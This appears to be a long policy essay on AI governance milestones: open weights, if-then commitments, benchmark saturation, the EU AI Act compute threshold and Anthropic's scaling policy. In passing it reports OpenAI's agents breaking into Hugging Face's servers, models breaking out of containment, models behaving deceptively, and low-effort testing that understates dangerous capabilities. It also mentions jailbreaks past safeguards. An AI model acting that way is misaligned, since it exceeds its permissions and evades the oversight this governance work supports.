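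Defenders sometimes need open models too. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use a commercial closed model to investigate. The model's safeguards blocked the work, and The Indian Express reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face's chief executive argued that systems able to stop one attack could stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who called this overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. One incident cannot settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models, and closed developers could meet some of this need by giving verified defenders a version with fewer restrictions.

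In July 2026 many companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that compares open models to the open-source software beneath most of the internet. The signatories argued that relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe, because those models can be stolen or misused. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Anthropic, which sells such access, refused to sign. But Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, rejected a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

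Keeping weights closed could also have lasting effects. If only a few companies have capable models, they decide who may use them, at what price and for what purposes. Other businesses then build around those companies' products, which makes the arrangement harder to change, and the companies gain money and influence to defend it. At the extreme, this concentration could enable the seizure of power that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear. Arrow and Fisher's argument applies to these harms too, because irreversible harm from waiting deserves the same extra weight as irreversible harm from release.

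Suppose that waiting adds to lasting concentration, with an expected loss of C. With perfect tests and no rival, waiting yields 90 − C, so it stops being the better choice once C exceeds 30. C depends heavily on who is waiting. One company that holds back one model for six months adds very little to it, particularly while others keep publishing. A law against all open weights could add a great deal. Legislators could repeal the law, but the companies it had enriched would have strong reasons to oppose repeal. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds the security concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without keeping advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

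A schedule for publication might reduce both risks. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes that leading companies commit to publishing capable open models at predictable intervals, once each model passes independent risk evaluations. In return, Congress would let them cooperate on security without breaking competition law. The evaluations would give companies time to learn about each model's risks, and the commitment would stop them from using each delay to justify another.

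The gap between open and closed models makes such a schedule hard to set. If open models keep trailing by four to seven months, a company that published its best model after a year would usually add little danger, because others would already have published something similar. For the same reason, few users would choose it over the newer Chinese models that the proposal is meant to displace. Publishing after two months would make the model much more attractive, but would leave evaluators very little time to decide whether it was safe.

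## If-then commitments and reassessment triggers: two proposals for choosing milestones

A developer about to publish a model's weights knows that it faces a decision. Most other decisions about AI don't come at an obvious time, so planners need to tie them to a milestone, which is an observable event or value. Two proposals differ on whether to choose the response in advance. In one, developers or regulators promise what they will do if an AI system shows a certain ability. In the other, officials agree beforehand on what to watch and decide how to respond when they see it.

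The first proposal is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and explained in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). It is a promise to take stated precautions if an AI system shows a stated capability, and to delay the system if the precautions are not ready. People who expect the capability next year and people who expect it never to arrive can accept the same promise, because the doubters expect it to require little more than running tests.

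### One commitment from threat to enforcement

Karnofsky's main example starts from the threat of chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make one that could cause a catastrophe, and even fewer of them want to. An AI model that advised novices as well as a human expert would could greatly increase the number of people able to make one.

He calls the ability that sets off the commitment a tripwire. In this case, a model crosses the tripwire if its guidance would give someone with a college education but no specialist experience a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person would have perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

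The ideal test would give novices a laboratory and the model, give a control group only search engines and textbooks, and count how many in each group succeed. Nobody can run this test, because the successful participants would have released a weapon. Testers can substitute a harmless microbe that is similarly hard to work with, but this is still slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play a future model over a chat service, find out where novices most need help, and turn the transcripts into quick automatic tests.

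Most tests in 2024 were simpler still, such as sets of questions about biology. A model that does badly on easy questions would probably be a poor adviser on weapons, but a good result is much less informative, because answering questions is far easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work.

If the model crosses the tripwire, the developer needs two safeguards. It may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and it must store the weights where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. Testers can try to defeat the first safeguard and approve it only if they fail. A developer that cannot provide both should not release the model or even keep it.

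Enforcement was the least developed part. Some companies involved their boards in these decisions and intended to commission outside audits. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities in the long run, and thought regulation would be necessary. In his example timetable, governments could start writing proven commitments into law after about two years, around late 2026.

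Safeguards take time to build, so the developer has to start before a model reaches the tripwire. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, meaning that the precautions begin when tests suggest that the capability is near. Suppose a model with the tripwire ability would score 80 on some test, the best scores rise by 5 points a month, and the safeguards take eight months. The developer has to start at a score of

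80 − 5 × 8 = 40

If progress then doubles to 10 points a month, models reach 80 after four months, when the safeguards are half built. So although an if-then commitment doesn't require anyone to predict when a capability will arrive, choosing the buffer still requires predicting how fast models will approach that capability.

### Choosing the tripwires

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed criteria for choosing tripwires, because companies had published theirs without explaining how they arrived at them. (He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage.)

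A tripwire should correspond to a plausible threat of very great damage. Karnofsky looked for threats with a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The AI ability that poses the threat should be one that might appear fairly soon, and it should be described precisely enough to design a test for it. The safeguards should be hard to put in place, because a developer should adopt quick and cheap ones as soon as the risk looks plausible, without waiting for a tripwire.

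These criteria exclude some real harms. AI might be very useful for fraud, for example, but early cases could prompt banks to improve their defences before the losses became too large.

Karnofsky ended up with six candidates:

- advising a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon
- helping states with moderate resources to develop much worse ones
- making professional persuasion far cheaper for the same effect
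- raising such a state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services
- finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities much faster
- automating or greatly speeding up AI research

Karnofsky paired the candidates with tests he called "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could in principle run and use within a year or so. For the first candidate, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to cause harm outside the test, but nobody would have a practical way to check, so he thinks the developer should act as though the danger may well be real. The Nth Country Experiment is a precedent from nuclear weapons, in which an American weapons laboratory challenged physicists with new doctorates to design a bomb without classified information.

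### Different evidence for different policies

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, sets out the second approach. Language models drafted most of it under the direction of human researchers, who checked and revised it. The report starts from the weakness of forecasts. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. Some heads of leading AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues concluded that governments should prepare for a range of futures and match each policy to the evidence most relevant to it.

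Security policy should respond to the capabilities that models have demonstrated. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a danger as soon as it exists, even before anyone can buy it. Governments therefore need access to models before release and staff who can test them. They also need to judge whether a new ability would help attackers in practice, since obstacles outside the model may still stop an attack.

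If AI disrupts the economy over years, officials can wait to observe effects such as job losses and changes in wages or productivity, then respond in proportion. But they have to prepare the response in advance, because retraining programmes, better unemployment insurance and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs all take years of legislative and administrative work. If AI suddenly replaced a great deal of mental work, even these measures might be inadequate, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time.

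Investment in capacity should continue throughout. Research programmes, training and the construction of computing infrastructure all take years, and stopping and restarting them with each new forecast is costly. The ability to evaluate AI systems will benefit a government whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

Sarma and colleagues also want explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise any assumptions that depend on AGI being far away.

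Both triggers need more detail to be usable. One doesn't specify whether a system must complete one such project in ten or nine in ten. "Half of AI research" could mean half the tasks, half the working hours or half the spending, and these shares may reach 50% in different years. AI companies are best placed to measure the automation of their own research, but competition gives them reasons not to share the results.

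### Promising in advance or deciding at the time

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating their indicators as trip wires that automatically trigger a response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that researchers meant to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues argue that people struggle to specify thresholds in advance, dispute their significance when a system crosses them, and cannot foresee all the circumstances that should shape the response.

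*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, draws the opposite lesson from similar history. It describes a promise people might have made in 2020 to pause AI development if models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' goals. The essay claims that models have since done or nearly done all of these things, and argues that companies should therefore pause, as they would have promised.

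This history can't settle the dispute, because people had mostly made no commitments tied to these milestones. It suggests that people get used to new AI abilities when they haven't committed to act on them. But some of the milestones would have made poor tripwires. A government that had promised to halt AI development when a model passed a professional examination would have acted on very weak evidence of danger.

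The choice depends on how many harmless models a threshold would catch and how badly pressure would distort a later decision. Suppose ten models cross a threshold over several years and three of them are dangerous. A company that keeps a promise to hold back models that cross it delays all ten. A company that decides case by case releases the seven harmless ones but, with a rival close behind, also persuades itself to release one of the dangerous ones. If that release causes a $100 billion catastrophe, the promise was better as long as delaying each harmless model cost less than about $14 billion. If the threshold had caught only one harmless model, that limit would be $100 billion.

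The example leaves out dangerous models that never cross the threshold. Someone using judgement might stop such a model, but a company might treat the uncrossed threshold as permission to release it.

Commercial pressure can also affect how a company interprets its promise. Karnofsky points out that early commitments used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which leave much room for argument about whether a model has reached the threshold. He also suggests that voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, allowing a company to stop complying if a rival that makes no such promise is close to building a more capable model. The clause is reasonable, since one company's restraint may achieve little in that case. But the company would be judging its rival's progress just when it had most to gain from concluding that the rival was close.

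The two proposals are closer than they first appear. Karnofsky describes if-then commitments as experiments, expects that many current tests could look ill-conceived after a year or two, and does not recommend commitments for risks that build up through many small incidents. Sarma and colleagues accept that security measures should depend on demonstrated capabilities, as they do in companies' own safety frameworks. A company can promise to hold back its own model more easily than a government can promise how it will respond to every company and rival state.

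Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described a 2024 proposal that falls between the two. The proposal is a blueprint that matches possible conditions to candidate responses. Governments could strengthen it by making the prepared response the default, which would take effect when the milestone was reached unless a named official published reasons for overriding it. Officials could then correct a badly chosen threshold, but anyone who wanted to ignore a threshold would have to justify it publicly.

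### Comparing six kinds of milestone

A milestone should be measurable, hard for those it restrains to manipulate, and early enough to leave time for a response. The response should be prepared in advance.

| Milestone | Early enough? | Measurable? | Can people game it? | Prepared response? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input, such as training computation | Usually, since developers plan it before training | Yes, if developers report it | Partly, by getting more from the same input | Possible, because a rule can name an exact amount |
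| Benchmark score | Often, but it may not indicate real danger | Yes, cheaply | Easily | Only if someone attaches one to the score |
| Real task | Yes, with a buffer | Slowly and at some expense | Less easily | Yes, in a good if-then commitment |
| Incident | Too late for that harm, perhaps early for a worse one | Only if people detect and report it | By concealing it | Often improvised |
| Economic effect | Only if disruption is gradual | Yes, after a delay | With difficulty | Only if officials build it beforehand |
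| Calendar date | Depends on who chose it and how | Perfectly | By postponing it | Only if the parties agree what happens on the date |

Training computation is easy to measure, but Sarma and colleagues note that it is necessary but not sufficient for capability. Tests on real tasks correspond more closely to the danger. For hacking, Karnofsky suggests having experts use a model to attack organisations that have agreed to take part. For persuasion, testers could compare the cost of changing one vote with AI to the cost with television advertising. Research ability is harder to test this way, because it may take months to find out whether an idea was any good.

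Incidents are persuasive milestones, but they come late. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, France convened a meeting of the UN Security Council on 23 September. It was the Council's first on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The American representative told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The incident contributed to a high-level meeting within about ten weeks, but governments had not agreed beforehand what they would do after such an event. Requiring companies to report near misses could give earlier warning.

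No single milestone in the table meets every criterion, so planners should use several together. A rise in training computation could trigger closer testing, a benchmark score could trigger a test on real tasks, and the result of that test could trigger the prepared response. The early steps can rely on rough measures because a false alarm leads only to more testing.

### How benchmarks expire

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years. One of their examples is MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. Human experts score about 90%. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many later models have scored in the high 80s.

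Early in 2026, the same RAND report said the best models were well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles. The claim about ARC-AGI-2 was already doubtful, given the 20 February scores in an earlier chapter of about 85% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In September, Epoch AI declared Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, saturated after an OpenAI model scored 97.6%, according to the technology news site QbitAI.

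Suppose a government had decided in March 2026 to prepare new rules once AI reached expert level on FrontierMath, and that the rules would take a year. AI would have met the trigger by September, and the rules would have been in force a year later. By then, models would have reached the top of the benchmark's scale, so officials could not have used it to measure how much further models had advanced.

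High scores can also mislead. When researchers removed an answer option from MMLU questions, GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. The specially tuned version of a model that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard differed substantially from the version it released.

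A developer gains customers from a high score in mathematics, but a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, such as those involving weapons, could spare it expensive safeguards. It could get a low score without cheating, by making little effort to bring out the model's full ability. Karnofsky therefore wants skilled researchers to have the time and resources to get the best performance they can from a model. Outside testers would be more credible, since they gain nothing from a low score.

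Sarma and colleagues recommend that organisations outside the AI companies run tests with new questions every month and private question sets under strict access controls. This would slow saturation but not prevent it, so a commitment tied only to a score on a particular benchmark can become useless while the danger is still growing. A commitment should instead name the ability that matters and let testers replace the test.

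### A deadline on the calendar

In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society manage, urged governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Red lines are prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Examples include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on developing systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

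The organisers chose 2026 because they expected effective intervention to become harder, both technically and politically. They cited a forecast that AI systems would be able to spread across the internet on their own by 2027, and possibly as early as late 2025. The date therefore depended on both a prediction about AI and the diplomatic calendar.

The deadline also left only about 15 months from the call's launch to put red lines into operation with robust enforcement. The organisers' own plan went no further by the end of 2026 than a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement starting them, so the deadline was more realistic for starting talks than for finishing them.

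By late November 2026, governments had reached no such agreement. The organisers had held six workshops, where the same six areas of risk kept coming up, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. But in September the UN's human rights chief was still calling for red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later that month President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI (Xinhua, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*).

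Some governments and companies accepted weaker commitments. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed France's Paris Call by late November, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The companies promised to have ways to shut down their models. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA said the text lacked enforcement power. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *Internationale Sicherheit der KI* (2026).

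On 25 November a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). It would still need approval from the full General Assembly in December. Russia's draft deals mainly with access to AI for development and excludes military uses, so it would not provide the agreement the campaigners wanted.

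A deadline for autonomous weapons has also slipped. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted governments to start negotiating an agreement on them in 2026. They instead gave themselves until 2028 to work on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

A date can force diplomats to put a subject on the agenda, but missing these deadlines had no consequence. When a law expires on a fixed date, legislators lose it if they do nothing. On 23 November Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December 2026, nearly eleven months before that deadline.

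## The compute threshold in the EU AI Act

The European Union has written one of these milestones, training computation, into law. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models (those that can do a wide range of tasks) pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, so the threshold is ten million billion billion operations.

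Lawmakers set the compute threshold to cover the most advanced models of the time. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training at that scale cost tens of millions of euros, which only a few companies were then spending.

### What follows from crossing the line

A developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the compute threshold or will cross it. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

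A developer can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model's capabilities show it poses no systemic risk, despite the computation used to train it (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the compute threshold. The current text of *Article 51*, reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, allows it to do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. They took up their posts in June 2026, ten months after the duties began to apply, so until then the Commission had to find such models without the panel's alerts.

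The same article lets the Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, which does not require a new law, although the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block it. The Commission must do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The article does not set a date for checking whether a change is necessary.

### Counting computation before the model exists

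Heim and Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute was the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. It correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Developers can't measure a benchmark score, and outsiders can't verify one, until the model has been trained.

There are two usual ways to estimate training compute. The first is to multiply the hardware's speed by the time it runs. If a developer has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them busy 40% of the time, together they average 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 operations after about 29 days. The second is to multiply the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by about six. For a model with 280 billion weights trained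 on 6 trillion tokens, this gives almost exactly 10^25 operations.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommended that developers report both estimates, because a large difference between them may reveal a false declaration. Undeclared training runs are harder to detect. Cloud companies could help, but it is unclear whether the Act gives officials a right to their data. The problem was still unsolved in November 2026, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computation.

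The Commission gets only a short early warning. Erben and colleagues estimated that a developer typically knows that a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the main training starts. In the hardware example, a developer that notified the Commission immediately would give it five to seven weeks' notice before training ended, while one that took the full two weeks allowed would give it three to five. If officials need four weeks to prepare an evaluation, that delay may mean they aren't ready when training ends.

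An early notice also contains little about risk, since nobody can test a model before it exists. Erben and colleagues therefore suggested that developers send one notice when they commit the chips, a more detailed one after training, and a third when the model is final.

### What the number leaves out

The amount of computation used to train a model predicts how accurately it will guess the next word, and predicts its average performance over many tasks fairly well, but it predicts any particular ability poorly. Two models trained with the same amount of computation could differ greatly in how much they help someone make a weapon, depending on their training data and on what their developers did after the main training.

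Training after the initial pre-training stage has become more important. DeepSeek spent about 20% of the computation for its R1 model on it, mostly to improve reasoning. Developers can also let a model do more computation each time it answers a question, which does not count towards the training total. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) cites OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering and solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, when earlier models had managed 2%. A newer model may even be stronger with less training computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, its weaker predecessor.

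For these reasons, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2024) recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. The AI Act mostly does this, so the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious mistake, and it becomes more likely as training methods improve.

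### How the threshold drifts

Suppose that some dangerous capability takes exactly 10^25 FLOP today. If developers need f times less computation each year for the same result, then after t years it takes

10^25 / f^t

If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a capability that first required 10^25 FLOP, the Act's threshold, needs about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP two years later, or one ninth of the threshold. With a sixfold gain each year, it needs about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or one thirty-sixth. If the first model with that capability cost €50 million to train, the threefold case brings the cost below €6 million in two years, even if chips get no cheaper. Many more companies could afford that, and the threshold would not require any of them to notify the Commission.

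The rate is very uncertain. The estimates that Barnett collected ran from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year, and at 60 the capability would need only 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP after two years, 1/3,600 of the legal threshold. There may not be a single rate, because a better training method may help much more with mathematics than with, say, persuasion. Erben and colleagues call the experiments that would settle the matter prohibitively expensive. They ask whether the authorities could fund a few targeted ones, in which researchers remove one improvement at a time and measure what is lost.

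These savings are a reason to lower the threshold, but developers have mostly used them to train larger models instead of cheaper ones. Between 2018 and 2024, the training computation of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to single out the leaders would have to rise at the same rate.

| What the threshold is meant to track | Assumed yearly change | Threshold after two years (FLOP) |
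| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed capability | Efficiency improves 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| A fixed capability | Efficiency improves 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| A fixed capability | Efficiency improves 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| The largest models | Training runs grow 4-fold | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| The largest models | Training runs grow 5-fold | 2.5 × 10^26 |

Even on the slowest assumptions in the table, the two aims call for thresholds that are 144 times apart after only two years.

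Erben and colleagues chose the second aim. They recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and regulators can examine only a limited number of models. They wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025.

The legal definition supports raising the threshold, since it compares a model with the most advanced ones available. But a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon does not become safer when a better model comes out. It may become safer if society builds up its defences, as Erben and colleagues point out, but somebody would have to check that this had happened. Raising the threshold is reasonable if the purpose is to learn what the next generation of models can do, but much harder to defend if the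 purpose is to monitor a known danger.

The power to designate models below the threshold is supposed to cover the gap. To use it, officials must notice a model without a compute figure to alert them, then argue that it is equivalent to the leading models. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, doubts that the law gives them much basis for that argument. In his view, the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category that stands in for how little anyone knows about these models. A lower threshold that only required developers to file a short report would at least help the Commission see where to look, and would take little of the time officials need for full evaluations.

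The official text as amended on 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, nine months after the research centre published the recommendation to raise it. The scientific panel met again on 23 November to plan its work on evaluations, hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not list the threshold among the topics.

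### Dates that moved in 2026

The law's timetable changed in 2026, though mostly for other kinds of AI. Parliament and the member states amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that came into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems. These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing (a 16-month delay), and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts (a one-year delay).

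Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the official reasons for the delay were that the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would apply them. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU only gave itself more time. The new dates do not depend on the standards being ready, so if the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between enforcing duties that companies don't know how to meet and postponing them a second time.

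Part of the postponement's effect is permanent. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally falls under them only if its developer later changes the design significantly. Companies therefore gained 16 months to sell systems that may stay outside the rules unless they are redesigned, and keeping to the new timetable will not bring those systems under the rules.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). Those duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

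The Commission's AI Office used its new powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent some requests, about safety and security, to developers of leading models, and others to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In the autumn the office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to report every case in which a model had broken out of containment and what they had changed as a result.

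The delay to the high-risk deadlines was public because legislators had to propose it, vote on it and give reasons. The effect of the compute threshold changes without a vote, because the number in the law stays the same while the models just below it become more capable. Officials can therefore change the rule's effect by doing nothing, and they don't have to defend the change.

### Putting revision into the rule

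*Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) criticised the Act for adopting the threshold "without provisions to update or revisit it". This is wrong, because Article 51 gives the Commission the power to update the threshold. But Reuel and Undheim also wanted the law to specify what would trigger a review. That criticism is fair, because Article 51 only requires updates "when necessary", which leaves the Commission to decide both when to review the threshold and what to consider.

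Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen studied this problem in a 2010 survey of American environmental, health and safety regulation. They looked for what they called planned adaptation, in which regulators commit at the outset to re-examining a rule and to gathering the evidence they will need to do so, and found that it was rare. A leading example is the Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its national air quality standards every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee, so officials do not have to decide that a review is necessary before they begin one.

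The AI Act meets about half of this standard for planned adaptation. The AI Office can gather evidence by continuously monitoring the technology and consulting a panel of scientists, but Article 51 doesn't require anyone to re-examine the threshold at a particular time.

Kolt and colleagues found a similar gap in other AI frameworks, including American and Chinese ones. Each can be changed, but none specifies what information should prompt a change. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to foresee every contingency tend to fail. This is a good reason not to write a formula for the threshold into law, particularly when estimates of efficiency differ by a factor of 20. It is a much weaker reason to leave out a timetable for reviewing the threshold, because officials who must review it can still decide to keep it.

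Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes reviews every three or six months for public bodies that use AI, and prepared responses that begin automatically when certain capabilities or incidents appear. He acknowledges that he has not tested the scheme. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, using evidence on how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved, and how fast training is becoming more efficient. Two reviews a year would be frequent enough under the slowest of Barnett's estimates, but under the fastest, the threshold would still be badly out of date between reviews.

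Reuel and Undheim warn that frequent revision can leave companies unsure of their obligations and give industry more chances to influence the rules. A developer planning a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would want to know whether the duties will still apply when the run ends. The Commission could announce each change some months before it took effect, but this would slow its response to a sudden jump in efficiency, and officials would have to rely on designating individual models in the meantime.

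A review date also needs someone who can enforce it. The Environmental Protection Agency has repeatedly missed its five-year deadlines, and campaigners have had to sue to make it finish a review.

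## Capability thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

The EU's threshold is based on the computation used to train a model, while Anthropic and OpenAI have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their frameworks require stronger safeguards. Each company tests its own models, decides whether they have reached a threshold, and can rewrite its framework. Since 2025, several models have come close enough to a threshold to show how well the companies keep such promises when doing so is expensive.

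### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was an early example of the if-then commitments that Karnofsky later explained. Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophic risks, such as a model directly causing thousands of deaths that would not otherwise have happened. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required higher levels for models with more dangerous abilities. Until May 2025, all of Anthropic's models ran under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse requests for help with weapons and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves.

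Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the ASL system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if its models advanced faster than its work on the safeguards for the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting a British government proposal, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The company had not yet written the safeguards for ASL-4, some of which depended on unsolved research problems, but it promised to write them before it reached ASL-3.

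Anthropic soon found it hard to test models on a timetable. The policy called for tests every three months, with a buffer wide enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company disclosed several lapses, which are still listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one area it had not designed the tests to establish the buffer, because its methods could not give confident predictions.

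Anthropic then lengthened the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. The longer interval is easy to defend, since a rushed test may miss a dangerous ability. But the buffer was the part of the policy that accounted for fast progress, and without it Anthropic had to judge how much warning it needed.

### ASL-3 as a precaution

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They were meant to stop people with modest resources from using the model to make chemical or biological weapons, and to keep sophisticated criminals from stealing its weights. They included classifiers, separate AI systems that check prompts and answers and block dangerous ones.

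Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 without having shown that the model was dangerous enough to need them. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy required the higher level if a model had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The second condition applied to Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic could act without first settling the difficult scientific question of whether the model had reached the threshold.

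The safeguards were ready because Anthropic had started early, publishing an outline of them in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3, but the company began putting the safeguards in place because it expected that a model released soon might.

Anthropic had also made two of its promises easier to keep. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, saying that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It argued that a weapons threat would involve many people using an unguarded model, and that they would be more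 likely to get one through a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards) than through theft by an employee. That is plausible, but the change came in the same month as the activation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company could have met the earlier standard.

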